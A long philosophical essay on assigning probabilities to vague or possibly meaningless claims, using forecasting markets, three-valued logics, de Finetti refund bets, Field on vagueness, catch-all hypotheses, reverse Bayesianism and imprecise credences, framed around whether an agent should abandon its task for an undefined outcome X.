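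Forecasts can differ because of who makes them and when, as well as how the question is defined. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a copy of the stronger question with Metaculus's criteria, and one snapshot shows an expected year of 2036. This is about four years later than Metaculus's median, though part of the difference may arise because Manifold gives an average, which a few very late dates can raise. Forecasts also change over time. In August 2025, the median on Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027, and by July 2026 it had moved 16 months later. The gap of about four years between the two Metaculus questions is fairly good evidence that definitions affect forecasts, since both medians come from one website on one day, probably with many of the same forecasters.

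A clearer question may also be further from what people wanted to know. In Manifold's very small market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the probability of yes was 76%. The answer depends on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. The clairvoyant could settle this because she knows how the creator will feel, but the market is then a bet on one person's use of a word, much like the informant's ticket on X.

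Forecasting websites can cancel a question that turns out to be unclear. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't settle how it applies to them, and resolves it as "ambiguous" when the facts themselves are unclear. In both cases no forecaster gains or loses points. Manifold returns traders' stakes when it cancels a market. De Finetti's refund works in the same way. A forecaster who expects a refund in unclear cases and enters 30% is giving "yes" a 30% probability on the condition that the question gets an answer.

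### Vague claims

The main objection to this view is that hardly any useful claim passes the clarity test completely. "The recession will end soon" and "she would be happier in Leeds" both fail, and even the claim about Heathrow leaves open how to judge it if the gauge breaks. If only perfectly defined claims had probabilities, people couldn't have credences about most things that matter to them.

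This is a good objection to a strict version of the test, but defenders of the test can reply that some claims are better defined than others, and that people can make a claim clearer. To check whether a vague claim is clear enough, one can list its reasonable readings and estimate a probability for each. If the probability of rain in London tomorrow is 0.62 on one reading, 0.58 on another and 0.55 on a third, "about 0.6" is useful without further definition. "AGI will arrive by the end of 2030" is much less clear. Metaculus's medians imply a probability above 1/2 for the weaker question and below 1/2 for the stronger one. "There is an outcome of enormous value" is even less clear. It is almost certainly true if it means that the agent would prefer some possible outcome to finishing its task, but if it means that some outcome has infinite utility, it has no probability in standard utility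 theory, which doesn't allow infinite utilities.

An agent that wants a usable claim about X can ask the informant for one thing that would definitely count as X and one that definitely wouldn't. The informant might say that a cure for Alzheimer's disease would count and a slightly better way of making cups would not. The agent can then price a ticket that pays if something clearly like the cure exists, loses if nothing like it does, and is refunded in borderline cases. If the informant can't think of anything that would count, the agent has no ticket to price.

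## The case for giving a probability to whether a claim means anything

An agent may not know whether a sentence makes a claim that could be true or false. Suppose it finds a note that reads "There is a florp in the next room". "Florp" may be a meaningless word the writer invented, or it may be plumbers' slang for a kind of valve. The answer depends on how people use the word, which is an ordinary fact about the world that the agent could check by calling the writer or asking a plumber. The agent can therefore give a probability to the sentence meaning something, even though it has no idea what a florp would be.

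This gives a position between the two described so far. Its holders agree that nobody can say how likely florps are until somebody says what a florp is. They add that an agent can be unsure whether anybody has said so, and that it can put a number on this doubt. The agent multiplies its credence that the sentence means something by its credence that the sentence is true if it does:

P(true) = P(meaningful) × P(true | meaningful).

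The formula follows from the usual definition of conditional probability, because a sentence can't state a truth without meaning something.

Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.3 that "X exists" means anything, and a credence of 0.01 that it is true if it does. (Both numbers are invented.) There are three ways things could be:

- The sentence is true: 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003.
- The sentence is false: 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297.
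- The sentence is neither, because it means nothing: 0.7.

These add up to 1. If "X" means nothing, then "X does not exist" means nothing either, so the agent's credence that "X does not exist" is true is only 0.297, not 0.997. The credences for the sentence and its negation therefore add up to 0.3. In *Supposition and desire in a non-classical setting*, Williams (2010) similarly thinks it far from clear that such credences should add up to 1 if some claims are neither true nor false.

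### Sentences with a meaningless part

Logicians have worked out what happens when a sentence that is neither true nor false is part of a longer one. In 1938 the Soviet logician Dmitri Bochvar proposed a logic with a third value besides true and false. According to *Multiple-valued Logics*, he read this value as "paradoxical" or "meaningless" and hoped to use it to avoid logical paradoxes. In his system, any sentence with a meaningless part is meaningless.

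The American logician Stephen Kleene reached the same tables by thinking about computers. A program that never halts gives no answer, and neither does a larger program that has to wait for it. These are the "weak" Kleene tables. Kleene also drew up "strong" tables, for a larger program that can answer as soon as one part settles the matter. Boem and Bonzio set the two systems side by side. They differ only when one part has the third value and the other doesn't:

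| One part | Other part | "Or", weak | "Or", strong | "And", weak | "And", strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | neither | neither | true | neither | neither |
| false | neither | neither | neither | neither | false |

The choice of table can change a probability a great deal. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain, and rain has nothing to do with X. In the strong tables, "it will rain or X exists" is true whenever it rains, so its credence is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.003) = 0.5015. In the weak tables, the sentence can be true only if "X exists" means something, so its credence is 0.3 × 0.505 = 0.1515, well below the 0.5 for rain alone.

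Bochvar's tables seem reasonable as an account of what a speaker has managed to say, since half of the sentence may be gibberish, but the strong tables are closer to how an agent should use the part it understands. The agent's credence in rain is still 0.5, and it should still take an umbrella if it would have before. If someone shouts "The house is on fire or X exists", a sensible listener will check for a fire without waiting for a definition of X.

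For this question, the third truth value has to be kept separate from ignorance. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) describes undefinedness in weak Kleene logic as a value in its own right rather than a lack of information. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014), which extends degrees of belief to Kleene's logic, describes the third value as "neutral" or "uncertain". The claim that Caesar had an even number of hairs is uncertain, but it is either true or false. The agent's credence of 0.7 is its uncertainty about whether "X exists" has the third value.

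### Getting the money back

De Finetti's tickets with a third result give a different number for X. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, traces the idea to a September 1928 typescript in which de Finetti calls a conditional statement "insignificant (neither true nor false)" if its condition isn't met. In his 1932 lectures, de Finetti gives the example of a bet on a football team that is void if the match ends in a draw.

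Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a claim is true, pays nothing if it is false, and returns its price if the claim is neither. The refund leaves the buyer no better or worse off, so only the other two cases affect the fair price. If the price is *p*, the buyer gains 1 − *p* when the claim is true and loses *p* when it is false. The expected gain is zero when

P(true) × (1 − *p*) = P(false) × *p*,

which gives

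*p* = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false)).

Suppose a bet pays £1 if a team wins and nothing if it loses, and is refunded if it draws. If the team has a probability of 0.5 of winning, 0.25 of drawing and 0.25 of losing, the fair price is 0.5/0.75, or about 67p. A similar bet on "X exists" is refunded if the claim is meaningless. If the claim has a probability of 0.003 of being true and 0.297 of being false, the fair price is 0.003/(0.003 + 0.297) = 0.01, or 1p.

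*Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2024) derives the same rule from betting odds and treats the result as the probability of the sentence. Under this rule, the probabilities of a claim and its negation again add up to 1, so "X does not exist" now gets 0.99. This fits a reading of "not" proposed in *The Logic of Conditional Negation* (Cantwell, 2008), where "not A" means that A is false if it has a truth value.

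So the agent has two numbers for X, 0.003 and 0.01, and only the first takes account of the doubt about meaning. If the agent's credence that "X exists" means something falls from 0.3 to 0.0003, the price with a refund is still 1p, while the credence that the sentence is true falls to 0.000003. An agent deciding whether to search for X should therefore start from 0.003, because it can't recover the time it spends if "X" turns out to mean nothing. The 0.01 is useful for other purposes, such as comparing forecasts on a website that cancels unclear questions.

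The rule also needs an exception for claims that are certain to be neither true nor false, because applying it to them requires dividing by zero. Mura (2011), in *Towards a New Logic of Indicative Conditionals*, leaves the probability undefined. Égré and colleagues set it to 1, so the claim and its negation both get 1. Mura's choice is clearly better for florps. Égré and colleagues, however, use the third value for "if" sentences whose first half is false, and they set aside other sources of undefinedness.

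Their treatment of "and" shows why this restriction matters. In their tables, a part that is neither true nor false is ignored, so "it will rain and X exists" is true if it rains and "X exists" means nothing. With the numbers above, this sentence has a probability of 0.5 × (0.003 + 0.7) = 0.3515, even though the probability of "X exists" is only 0.01. Égré and colleagues accept that a sentence joined by "and" can be more probable than one of its parts. This is sensible for a pair of conditional bets, where one can still win after the other is void, but a forecast of rain shouldn't make X more believable.

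*The laws of non-bivalent probability* (Cantwell, 2006) treats the problem more generally, considering languages in which a sentence can be true, false or neither. It interprets probabilities as betting prices and works out the conditions they must meet to avoid a Dutch book. An agent can therefore bet coherently without assuming that every sentence is true or false. But the number to use for X still depends on what a ticket pays in the third case. If tickets on meaningless sentences lose, the fair price for X is 0.3p, and if the seller refunds them, it is 1p. An agent could be coherent under either contract. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022) go further and call the usual bets and Dutch books "of doubtful use" outside classical logic.

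### Credences that add up to less than 1

The philosopher Hartry Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, reached a similar pattern of credences by studying vague words. His example is the sentence "Sam is rich". Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 that Sam is definitely rich, 0.3 that he is definitely not, and 0.5 that he is a borderline case. On Field's account, the agent's degree of belief should be 0.2 in "Sam is rich" and 0.3 in "Sam is not rich". These add up to 0.5, which is 1 minus the credence that Sam is a borderline case. Field holds that regarding a sentence as indeterminate consists in having degrees of belief in it and its negation that add up to less than 1.

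Field's reason is that some questions seem misguided rather than merely unanswerable. Nobody outside a black hole can find out certain details of its interior, but it still makes sense to wonder about them. If Joe is a borderline case, and you know everything about his money and the society he lives in, it seems pointless to keep wondering whether he is really rich. Timothy Williamson thinks there is a fact about whether Joe is rich, but that nobody can know it. An agent who shares this view has no reason to let the two credences add up to less than 1. Field finds the view "beyond belief", and it is hard to see what could fix the exact sum of money at which a person becomes rich.

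The credences in "X exists" and its negation follow the same pattern, because 0.003 and 0.297 add up to only 0.3. But Field keeps the law of excluded middle, which Bochvar and Kleene give up, so he gives "Sam is rich or Sam is not rich" a credence of 1, even though its two halves have credences of only 0.2 and 0.3. In both Kleene systems, a sentence of this form is neither true nor false when its parts are neither, so "X exists or X does not exist" would have a credence of only 0.3.

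Field's rule fits vague claims better than claims that may be gibberish. It is attractive for "rich" because Sam will fall on one side of the line wherever someone draws it. But "florp" has no such line, and if the agent suspects that the word means nothing, it should not be certain of "there is a florp or there isn't".

Another approach to vagueness works even less well for gibberish. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (2017) discusses Nicholas Smith's view that a degree of belief is an expected truth value, where truth comes in degrees. If borderline cases are half true, the agent's credence that Sam is rich is 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45, which isn't unreasonable. But if meaningless sentences also counted as half true, "X exists" would get 0.353, and a sentence that was certain to be meaningless would get 0.5.

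### Two readings of one sentence

An agent can often list what a sentence might mean and average its credences across those meanings. Field gives an example that suits this method. Before Newton, people did not distinguish an object's mass from its weight, and on the earth's surface the two are almost exactly proportional. On the moon an object weighs about a sixth as much as on earth, so a stone there can have more mass than a stone on earth and still weigh less.

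Suppose an old book contains the sentence "The stone on the moon is heavier than the stone in the garden." An agent has a credence of 0.8 that the moon stone has more mass and 0.1 that it has more weight. If the agent thinks that the writer meant either mass or weight, and that each is equally likely, its credence that the sentence is true should be

(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45.

If the writer lived before Newton, however, there may be no fact about whether he meant mass or weight. The sentence is then clearly true only if the moon stone has both more mass and more weight. Given where the stones are, more weight implies more mass, so this has a probability of 0.1. The sentence is clearly false if the moon stone has neither, which has a probability of 0.2. The remaining 0.7 is the probability that the sentence has no definite truth value.

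Averaging is therefore right when the writer meant one thing and the agent doesn't know which. If nothing settles what the writer meant, Field's method is right. The two methods give similar probabilities if the readings mostly agree. For the London forecast with readings at 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55, the plain average is about 0.58. Field's method gives the probability of rain on all three readings, which can't exceed 0.55 and will be close to it if nearly all the days that count as rainy on one reading also count on the others.

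### Doubts that thinking could settle

Some doubts about meaning don't depend on how a writer used a word. For example, the definitions of standard utility theory determine whether "infinite utility" means anything in that theory. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about what follows from a definition, so a perfect reasoner's credence that the phrase is meaningful would be either 0 or 1.

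Real agents are not perfect reasoners, and the mathematician in 1700 was right to be unsure about Mersenne's number. An agent that has never studied utility theory can similarly be unsure whether "infinite utility" means anything. But it will lose money to anyone who has looked up the definition. If its credence is 0.3, it will pay 29p for a ticket that pays £1 if the phrase has a meaning in the standard theory, and the seller will know the ticket is worthless.

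The intermediate view gives Lučiūnas some of what he asked for. If he can't tell whether a phrase is nonsense, he may have a credence above zero that it means something, and perhaps also that the sentence containing it is true. Under the standard theory, though, the definition proves that the phrase has no meaning, which is the proof he requested.

### What the number is about

A more serious difficulty is that a credence that a sentence is true is different from a credence in the claim it expresses. Someone who knows no Finnish might be 95% confident that a sentence in a Finnish encyclopaedia is true, because encyclopaedias are usually right. If the sentence means that a certain lake is frozen every January, she has still formed no opinion about the lake. She also can't tell whether the sentence is worth anything to her.

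The credence of 0.003 for "X exists" is in the same position. Suppose the agent thinks that the informant may be talking about a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a dead chemist's notebooks, with a probability of 0.2, or about a winning lottery ticket in a desk, with a probability of 0.1. Its credence that the cure exists is 0.005, and its credence that the ticket exists is 0.02. Assume that what the informant is talking about makes no difference to whether either exists. The agent's credence that "X exists" is true is then

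(0.2 × 0.005) + (0.1 × 0.02) = 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003.

If the cure is worth 1,000,000 to the agent and the ticket 500, multiplying 0.003 by 1,000,000 gives 3,000. This is wrong, because two-thirds of the 0.003 comes from the ticket. Multiplying each part by its own value gives 1,000 + 1 = 1,001. Even this is only the expected value of whatever the informant is talking about. The cure may exist whether or not the informant has heard of it, so an agent deciding whether to read the notebooks needs its credence in the cure itself. (What to enter for the case in which "X" means nothing is a further problem.)

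The sentence "X exists" therefore contributes little to the agent's choice. The agent needs a probability and a value for each thing the sentence might mean, and the notebooks and the desk are different places to look. If the agent has no idea what the sentence might mean, it has nothing to multiply 0.003 by. The credence of 0.3 can still justify an easy step such as asking the informant what X is, much as the reader of the encyclopaedia might pay for a translation if she thought the sentence could matter to her.

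### Who supplies the readings

All this assumes that someone can list the acceptable readings. Field points out a problem with this even for ordinary vague words. Many philosophers say that a sentence is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable interpretation. An acceptable interpretation of "rich" has to include everyone who is definitely rich and exclude everyone who definitely isn't. But this uses "definitely" to explain "definitely". Field doesn't see how to avoid this circularity, though he thinks people can understand a word without defining it in other terms, as they do with "not".

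The circle does little harm for "rich", because everyone agrees that a billionaire is rich. But nobody has given a clear case of X, so an agent that supplies its own readings can get almost any answer it likes. The sentence is almost certainly true if "X" means a chair and almost certainly false if it means a perpetual-motion machine. An agent that is excited by the word "enormous" may think mainly of splendid readings and give them far too much weight.

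The agent should treat each reading as a hypothesis about what the informant means and look for evidence. If the informant is the chemist's widow and has been talking about his papers, the cure is a good candidate and the perpetual-motion machine is not. If she can't name anything that would count as X, the agent should lower its credence that the word means anything, but it needn't go to zero, because people often pass on words they can't explain. She may be repeating something her husband said, and he may have known exactly what he meant. He may also have meant something that nobody else has thought of, and that is therefore missing from every list of readings.

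## The case for reserving probability for outcomes nobody has thought of

An agent that can't list every possibility can still add an entry for whatever its list leaves out. Supporters of this approach hold that outcomes nobody has thought of are real possibilities, and that an agent can give them some probability as a group without describing any of them. For example, a physician in 1348 would have been right to allow for a cause of plague he had never heard of.

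The main argument for reserving this probability is that people have often discovered things nobody had thought of, so they should expect to do so again. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, credits this argument to the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin and finds it compelling. The argument suggests that an agent should reserve more than zero probability for such outcomes, but it doesn't determine how much.

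### The catch-all

Shimony called this extra entry the catch-all. If the physician's list contains bad air and an unlucky conjunction of planets, his catch-all is "the cause is neither of these". He understands this statement even though he can't imagine what would make it true. Howard's clairvoyant could determine whether it is true by checking the two causes on the list, but she could not do the same for a claim about a florp.

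The catch-all makes it hard for the physician to learn from evidence. Suppose he gives bad air 0.5, the planets 0.3 and the catch-all 0.2, and then hears that the plague reached the ports before the inland towns. This had a probability of 0.1 under each of his listed causes. To use Bayes' theorem, he also needs its probability under the catch-all. But the catch-all covers fleas, spoiled grain and countless other causes, and the probability differs from one to another, so the figure he needs is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely each one is. He can't calculate that average because he can't list the causes.

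The catch-all's updated probability depends heavily on the missing figure, which is the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. If that figure is 0.01, the catch-all's probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.02, and if it is 0.9, the catch-all's probability rises to about 0.69.

The physician can still compare bad air with the planets, because the ratio of their probabilities stays at 5 to 3 however likely the evidence is under the catch-all. He can also judge roughly whether the catch-all has become more probable, which happens whenever the evidence is more likely under it than under the listed causes on average. If the evidence had a probability of one in a million under every listed cause, it is hard to believe that it was even less likely under the unlisted ones, so he should probably become more confident that he has missed something.

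Even a catch-all such as "none of the above" may not cover every possibility a person has missed. In *Do You Know What I Mean?*, Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026) imagine two people discussing the price of oil, one in dollars and the other in yuan. The yuan speaker knows that the price can fall below zero, as it briefly did early in the Covid pandemic, while the dollar speaker thinks this is impossible. If the yuan speaker says that the price will be under 200 yuan (30 dollars in the example), the dollar speaker can understand "from 0 to 30 dollars" but has no statement that covers the rest. Adding "none of the above" to a list of prices from zero upwards doesn't help, because the dollar speaker takes it to be a contradiction. Guerdjikova and colleagues therefore add a symbol for an event that includes everything a speaker can express and possibly more. The speaker can't divide this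 event, so he can't separate out the part he has missed and give it its own probability.

### Being unaware and being certain

*Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) shows that being unaware of a claim and having zero credence in it lead to different choices. The physician was unaware of the possibility of a bacterium carried by fleas, so it would be inaccurate to say he or she had zero credence in it. Greco described the card missing from the poker player's model as a case of zero credence.

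His definition uses the idea of a *null* event. An event is null for an agent if changing what its options yield in that event never affects which option it prefers. Let E be the event that fleas carry the plague. A sceptic who has heard the theory and gives it zero credence treats E as null. He is certain of not-E, so he cares what he gets if not-E happens and doesn't treat it as null. For an agent that is unaware of E, both E and not-E are null.

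Schipper makes this possible, even though either E or not-E must happen, by using several spaces of outcomes, some with a richer vocabulary than others. A rich space has outcomes in which fleas carry the plague and outcomes in which they don't. The physician's space only distinguishes between bad air and planets as causes of the plague, so neither E nor not-E can be expressed in it. An option has payoffs in every space, but the physician ranks his options only by their payoffs in his own, so changing the payoffs attached to E or to not-E doesn't change his ranking.

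The sceptic should think a ticket that pays £1 if fleas don't carry the plague is worth £1. An unaware agent would attach no value to this ticket or to one that pays £1 if they do. But anyone who reads the ticket learns about the flea theory. Schipper concedes that facing a choice can make people aware of new possibilities, as when a buyer reads the small print of a contract, and that this may make the necessary experiments impossible. He prefers to interpret the theory as an observer's beliefs about what the agent would choose. This interpretation makes the theory hard to test, but the distinction between disbelief and unawareness is still useful. Greco's description fits a player who has thought of the earl of quills and dismissed it, and who would bet heavily against it. It fits less well if she has never thought of the card.

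In Schipper's framework, an agent can never know that it is unaware of a particular event, since knowing this would require having the event in mind. It may still know that there is something it is unaware of. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) uses a logic in which an agent can believe this. The logic represents whatever the agent has missed with "shadow propositions", placeholders for claims that the agent can't state. When the agent becomes aware of a new claim, it may decide that one of the placeholders stood for that claim.

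### Making room for a new outcome

An agent that discovers a new possibility has to assign it some probability. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) give a theory of how beliefs should change as an agent becomes aware of more possibilities. One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back or sink, but not that he might find a new continent.

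Suppose Columbus starts with a credence of 0.6 that he will reach Asia and 0.4 that he will fail. (These numbers are invented.) Someone then persuades him that he might run into an unknown continent instead, and he gives this a probability of 0.20. That leaves 0.80 for the two old outcomes. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the old outcomes keep their ratio of 3 to 2:

- Reaching Asia: 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48.
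- Failing: 0.80 × 0.4 = 0.32.
- Finding a new continent: 0.20.

It has this name because it is ordinary Bayesian learning in reverse. If Columbus later rules out the continent, he divides the other two credences by 0.80 and returns to 0.6 and 0.4.

The rule rests on the attractive assumption that if two bets pay the same as each other whenever Columbus finds a continent, discovering that possibility shouldn't change which bet he prefers. But the theory doesn't determine the figure of 0.20. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't explain where an agent's starting credences come from either. This is a fair reply, but an agent that wants a number still doesn't have one. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2019), in *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, had the same problem when they applied the rule to accident law, where a court case may reveal that a product can cause a new kind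 of injury. They had to add the assumption that the outcomes of different activities are independent.

Halpern and Piermont object that the ratios of old credences should sometimes change. In their example, an agent thinks he very likely understands a situation fully. He sees someone behaving oddly and concludes that she is probably irrational. He then becomes aware of a fact he had never considered, which shows that he didn't understand the situation as well as he thought. He now finds it more likely that she has a good reason for her behavior. The ratio of his credences in "she is rational" and "she is irrational" has therefore changed, even though both are old claims.

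Columbus could reason the same way. If a continent might be missing from his charts, the charts may also be wrong about the distance to Asia. He might then lower his probability of 0.6 to 0.4, leave the other at 0.4, and give the continent 0.2. Philosophers have also debated the rule, including Anna Mahtani and, in a joint paper, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson.

A defender of the rule can reply that Columbus has learned both that there is a new possibility and that his charts are unreliable. Piermont (2021) separates these steps in *Unforeseen Evidence*, using the example of a patient who has one of three diseases, with a probability of 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/4 for C. A doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the patient's tests rule out C2. The patient first divides the 1/4 for C between the variants. If he gives 1/8 to each, ruling out C2 leaves a total of 7/8,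 and dividing by this gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. However he divides the 1/4, A remains twice as likely as B, because the news counts against neither.

The ratio stays the same here because C2 lies entirely inside C. News about unreliable charts is different because it bears on every outcome that Columbus had considered. Piermont shows that such evidence can change an agent's credences almost without limit, except that whatever had a probability of zero stays at zero. Reverse Bayesianism is therefore reasonable when a discovery is unrelated to the agent's grounds for its old credences. This may not happen often, since every discovery is also evidence that the old list was incomplete. An agent that already had a catch-all learns less from this than one that thought its list was complete.

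### A utility for something nobody can describe

In the 2013 theory, agents never expect to discover anything. Columbus's two original credences add up to 1, so he acts as if his list were complete, however many surprises he has had before. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a catch-all outcome, *x*, meaning "none of the above". It may stand for one unknown outcome, many or none.

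Their example is a choice between two medicines for the same condition, each of which can succeed or fail. Doctors have used one for years. The other is new and did better in trials, but it may have side effects nobody has foreseen. The agent can bet on an unforeseen outcome only if someone could settle the bet. The prize can therefore be *x*, "whatever new outcome turns up", only in cases where one does, because otherwise there would be nothing to hand over.

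With this restriction and some standard assumptions about consistent choice, Karni and Vierø prove that the agent's choices fix a probability for each case and a utility for *x*. To see how this works, give success a utility of 100 and failure 0, and suppose the agent's credences are as follows:

| | Success | Failure | Something unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| New medicine | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

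The old medicine has an expected value of 70, and the new one has an expected value of 80 + 0.1*u*, where *u* is the utility of *x*. These are equal when *u* is −100, so an agent that takes the old medicine has a *u* below −100, and one that takes the new medicine has a *u* above it. We can infer the probabilities from the agent's bets. For example, if it gives the new medicine a 0.1 probability of having an unforeseen outcome, it should think 10p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if that happens.

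Someone might bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed than the old one, yet still take the old one. Her choice would be hard to explain if success and failure were the only outcomes she had in mind. Karni and Vierø treat this pattern as a sign that she is allowing for an outcome she can't describe.

They also consider what happens to the catch-all after a discovery. Explorers who mapped a new region had less of the earth left to find, but the discovery of the structure of DNA suggested that there was more to learn than biologists had thought. Suppose Columbus had given a probability of 0.48 to reaching Asia, 0.32 to failure and 0.20 to a catch-all before he sailed. On hearing about a possible continent, he might give it 0.15, keep 0.05 for other surprises and leave the probabilities of Asia and failure unchanged. If he still thinks that other surprises have a probability of 0.20,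 he has to take the continent's probability from Asia and failure. If he gives the continent 0.10, for instance, Asia and failure fall proportionally to 0.42 and 0.28.

Karni and Vierø lean towards treating *u* as a measure of how the agent feels about the unknown, rather than of how good the unforeseen outcome is. They call it the agent's "utility of, or attitude toward, the unknown", and take a higher value to show excitement and a lower one to show fear. It can't measure the outcome, since the agent has a *u* even if there is no unknown outcome to measure. Their assumptions also don't require *u* to match the utility that the agent gives to a new side effect once doctors have identified it.

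Still, *u* can be based on evidence rather than mood. A doctor who knows that most unforeseen side effects have been mild and a few have been terrible could use that record to estimate how bad they are on average. But she might make the same choices as a patient who is simply nervous about new things. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether an estimate or nervousness led to them, so a high *u* is no evidence that unknown outcomes are good.

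The result supports DL's view a little. He wanted an intelligent agent to take account of things whose value it doesn't yet know, and Karni and Vierø show that an agent can do this consistently. But *u* can just as consistently be negative or zero, so the result doesn't require an agent to seek out the unknown.

A different theory by Grant and Quiggin comes closer to what Lučiūnas needs. As Karni and Vierø describe it, unforeseen outcomes come in two kinds, one better than every ordinary outcome and one worse. Any action that may bring a favourable surprise then ranks above every action that brings no surprises. An agent like this would drop its task to look for X. However, the theory assumes this ranking, so it can't be used to argue that agents ought to have such preferences.

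A single catch-all may also be too crude. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, models agents who sense in advance that unknowns differ. The patient might divide her 0.1 into 0.08 for unforeseen harms, with an average utility of −150, and 0.02 for unforeseen benefits, with an average of 100. These contribute −12 + 2 = −10, the same as a single catch-all with a *u* of −100. The division makes it easier to use evidence, because the patient can ask how often new medicines have turned out to have unexpected benefits. Anyone who assigns most of the 0.1 to benefits should then have a reason for doing so.

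### Counting what has turned up only once

In some situations, an agent can estimate the size of the catch-all from data. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 moths in a trap. They belong to 30 species, and 12 of those species have turned up exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next moth belongs to a new species is

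number of species seen once / number of moths seen = 12/100 = 0.12.

This works because any of the 100 moths could equally have been the last to arrive. The last moth would have been a new species only if no other moth of its species was in the trap, which is true of 12 of the 100. If the next moth comes from the same population, it should have about a 12% chance of being a new species.

Other rules for the same problem can give very different answers. Schipper discusses a rule with two adjustable numbers, α and θ. After *T* moths of *K* species, the probability of a new species is

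(α*K* + θ) / (*T* + θ).

A higher θ means the agent expected more novelty to begin with, and a higher α means past novelties raise its expectation of future ones more. Setting α to 0 and θ to 1 gives a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, under which the naturalist's probability of a new species is 1/101, about 1%. If α is 0.5 and θ is 1, the probability is 16/101, about 16%. Schipper shows how to work out α and θ from an agent's choices, so the two parameters describe the agent's expectations about moths, which may be wrong.

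The two-number rule obeys reverse Bayesianism, because a new species lowers the probabilities of all the known ones in the same proportion. It also gives the number that reverse Bayesianism leaves open, once an agent has chosen α and θ.

All these methods need repeated samples from a stable source. If the naturalist moves her trap to another forest, her 12 single moths are little help in predicting what she will catch there. Schipper suggests that a research funder could use such a rule to predict how often a project will produce something new, if each round of funding follows a similar procedure. This condition is hard to meet because discoveries change what people can discover next. The microscope, for example, revealed a kind of life that nobody could have predicted from earlier discoveries.

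Outcome X is a much harder case than the funder's. The agent has no earlier draws from the source of X, so the Good–Turing estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. Even with a good sample, the agent could estimate only the probability that something new turns up. The naturalist's 12%, for example, doesn't measure how likely the next species is to be valuable.

### What a reserved share does for outcome X

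Suppose the agent reserves a probability of 0.05 (or, if it prefers, a range of probabilities) for its search turning up something important that it hasn't thought of. Anywhere from none to all of that 0.05 could belong to *vastly good* outcomes, and the rest belongs to outcomes that are harmful or only moderately useful. Since the task is worth 10, the search is better only if the unforeseen outcomes have an average value above 200. The agent can't work out that average from the catch-all probability alone. The informant's word "enormous" might justify a higher estimate, but only as far as the agent has grounds to trust her.

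The agent also needs a catch-all for the task, because the task could lead to something unforeseen too. Alexander Fleming wasn't looking for penicillin in 1928 when he found it in mould that had spoiled a dish of bacteria. If the task and the search are equally likely to lead to something unforeseen, and the surprises are equally good on average, the catch-all adds the same amount to both and the agent should do the task. It should favour the search only if it has reason to think that surprises there are more likely or better.

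The reserved share is more useful as a reason for caution. An agent that expects to have missed something should keep some time and money free and avoid steps it can't undo, because both help whether the surprise is good or bad.

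## The case for ranges of probability or suspended judgement

An agent that reserves a probability of 0.05 for things it hasn't thought of will struggle to explain why it chose 0.05 and not 0.02 or 0.2. Some philosophers and economists think it shouldn't choose a single number, because a credence should be only as exact as the agent's reasons justify. They think the agent should hold a range of probabilities and suspend judgement when the range is too wide to answer a question.

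### Probabilities without numbers

Keynes argued in 1921 that many probabilities have no numerical value and that people can't always rank them. He imagined someone setting out for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. The barometer is a reason to expect dry weather and the clouds are a reason to expect rain, but nothing determines how much each should count. Keynes thought that rain might then be neither more likely than dry weather, nor less likely, nor equally likely. He added that the walker could reasonably decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

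In the same year, the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A champagne maker knows roughly what share of the bottles will burst and can treat the loss as a normal cost. Someone launching a new kind of business has no similar cases to base an estimate on.

Later theorists brought numbers back by using several at once. A *credal set* is a set of probability functions that together represent an agent's beliefs. The walker's set might contain these two functions and everything between them:

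- P₁(rain) = 0.4, P₁(dry) = 0.6
- P₂(rain) = 0.7, P₂(dry) = 0.3

Each function obeys the ordinary rules of probability, and the walker's credence in rain is the range from 0.4 to 0.7. It is as if he had committed 0.4 to rain and 0.3 to dry weather, and left the other 0.3 uncommitted. (On one reading, the probability missing from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is ignorance of this kind.)

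This differs from a credence of 1/2. Someone with a credence of 1/2 in rain is indifferent between a ticket that pays £100 if it rains and one that pays £100 if it stays dry, since each is worth £50 to her. If the rain prize goes up by £1, she prefers the rain ticket. For the walker, the rain ticket is worth from £40 to £70 and the dry ticket from £30 to £60. An extra £1 on the rain prize doesn't help him choose, because the rain ticket is still worth less than the dry ticket under P₁ (£40.40 against £60) and more under P₂ (£70.70 against £30). A small piece of evidence for rain would also lead her to prefer the rain ticket, while he would remain undecided.

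The range also doesn't mean that one number in it is correct and the walker doesn't know which. If he thought P₁ and P₂ were equally likely to be correct, he could average them into a single credence of 0.55. But an agent with no grounds for weighting the three methods of drawing Bertrand's chord could keep the whole range from 1/4 to 1/2.

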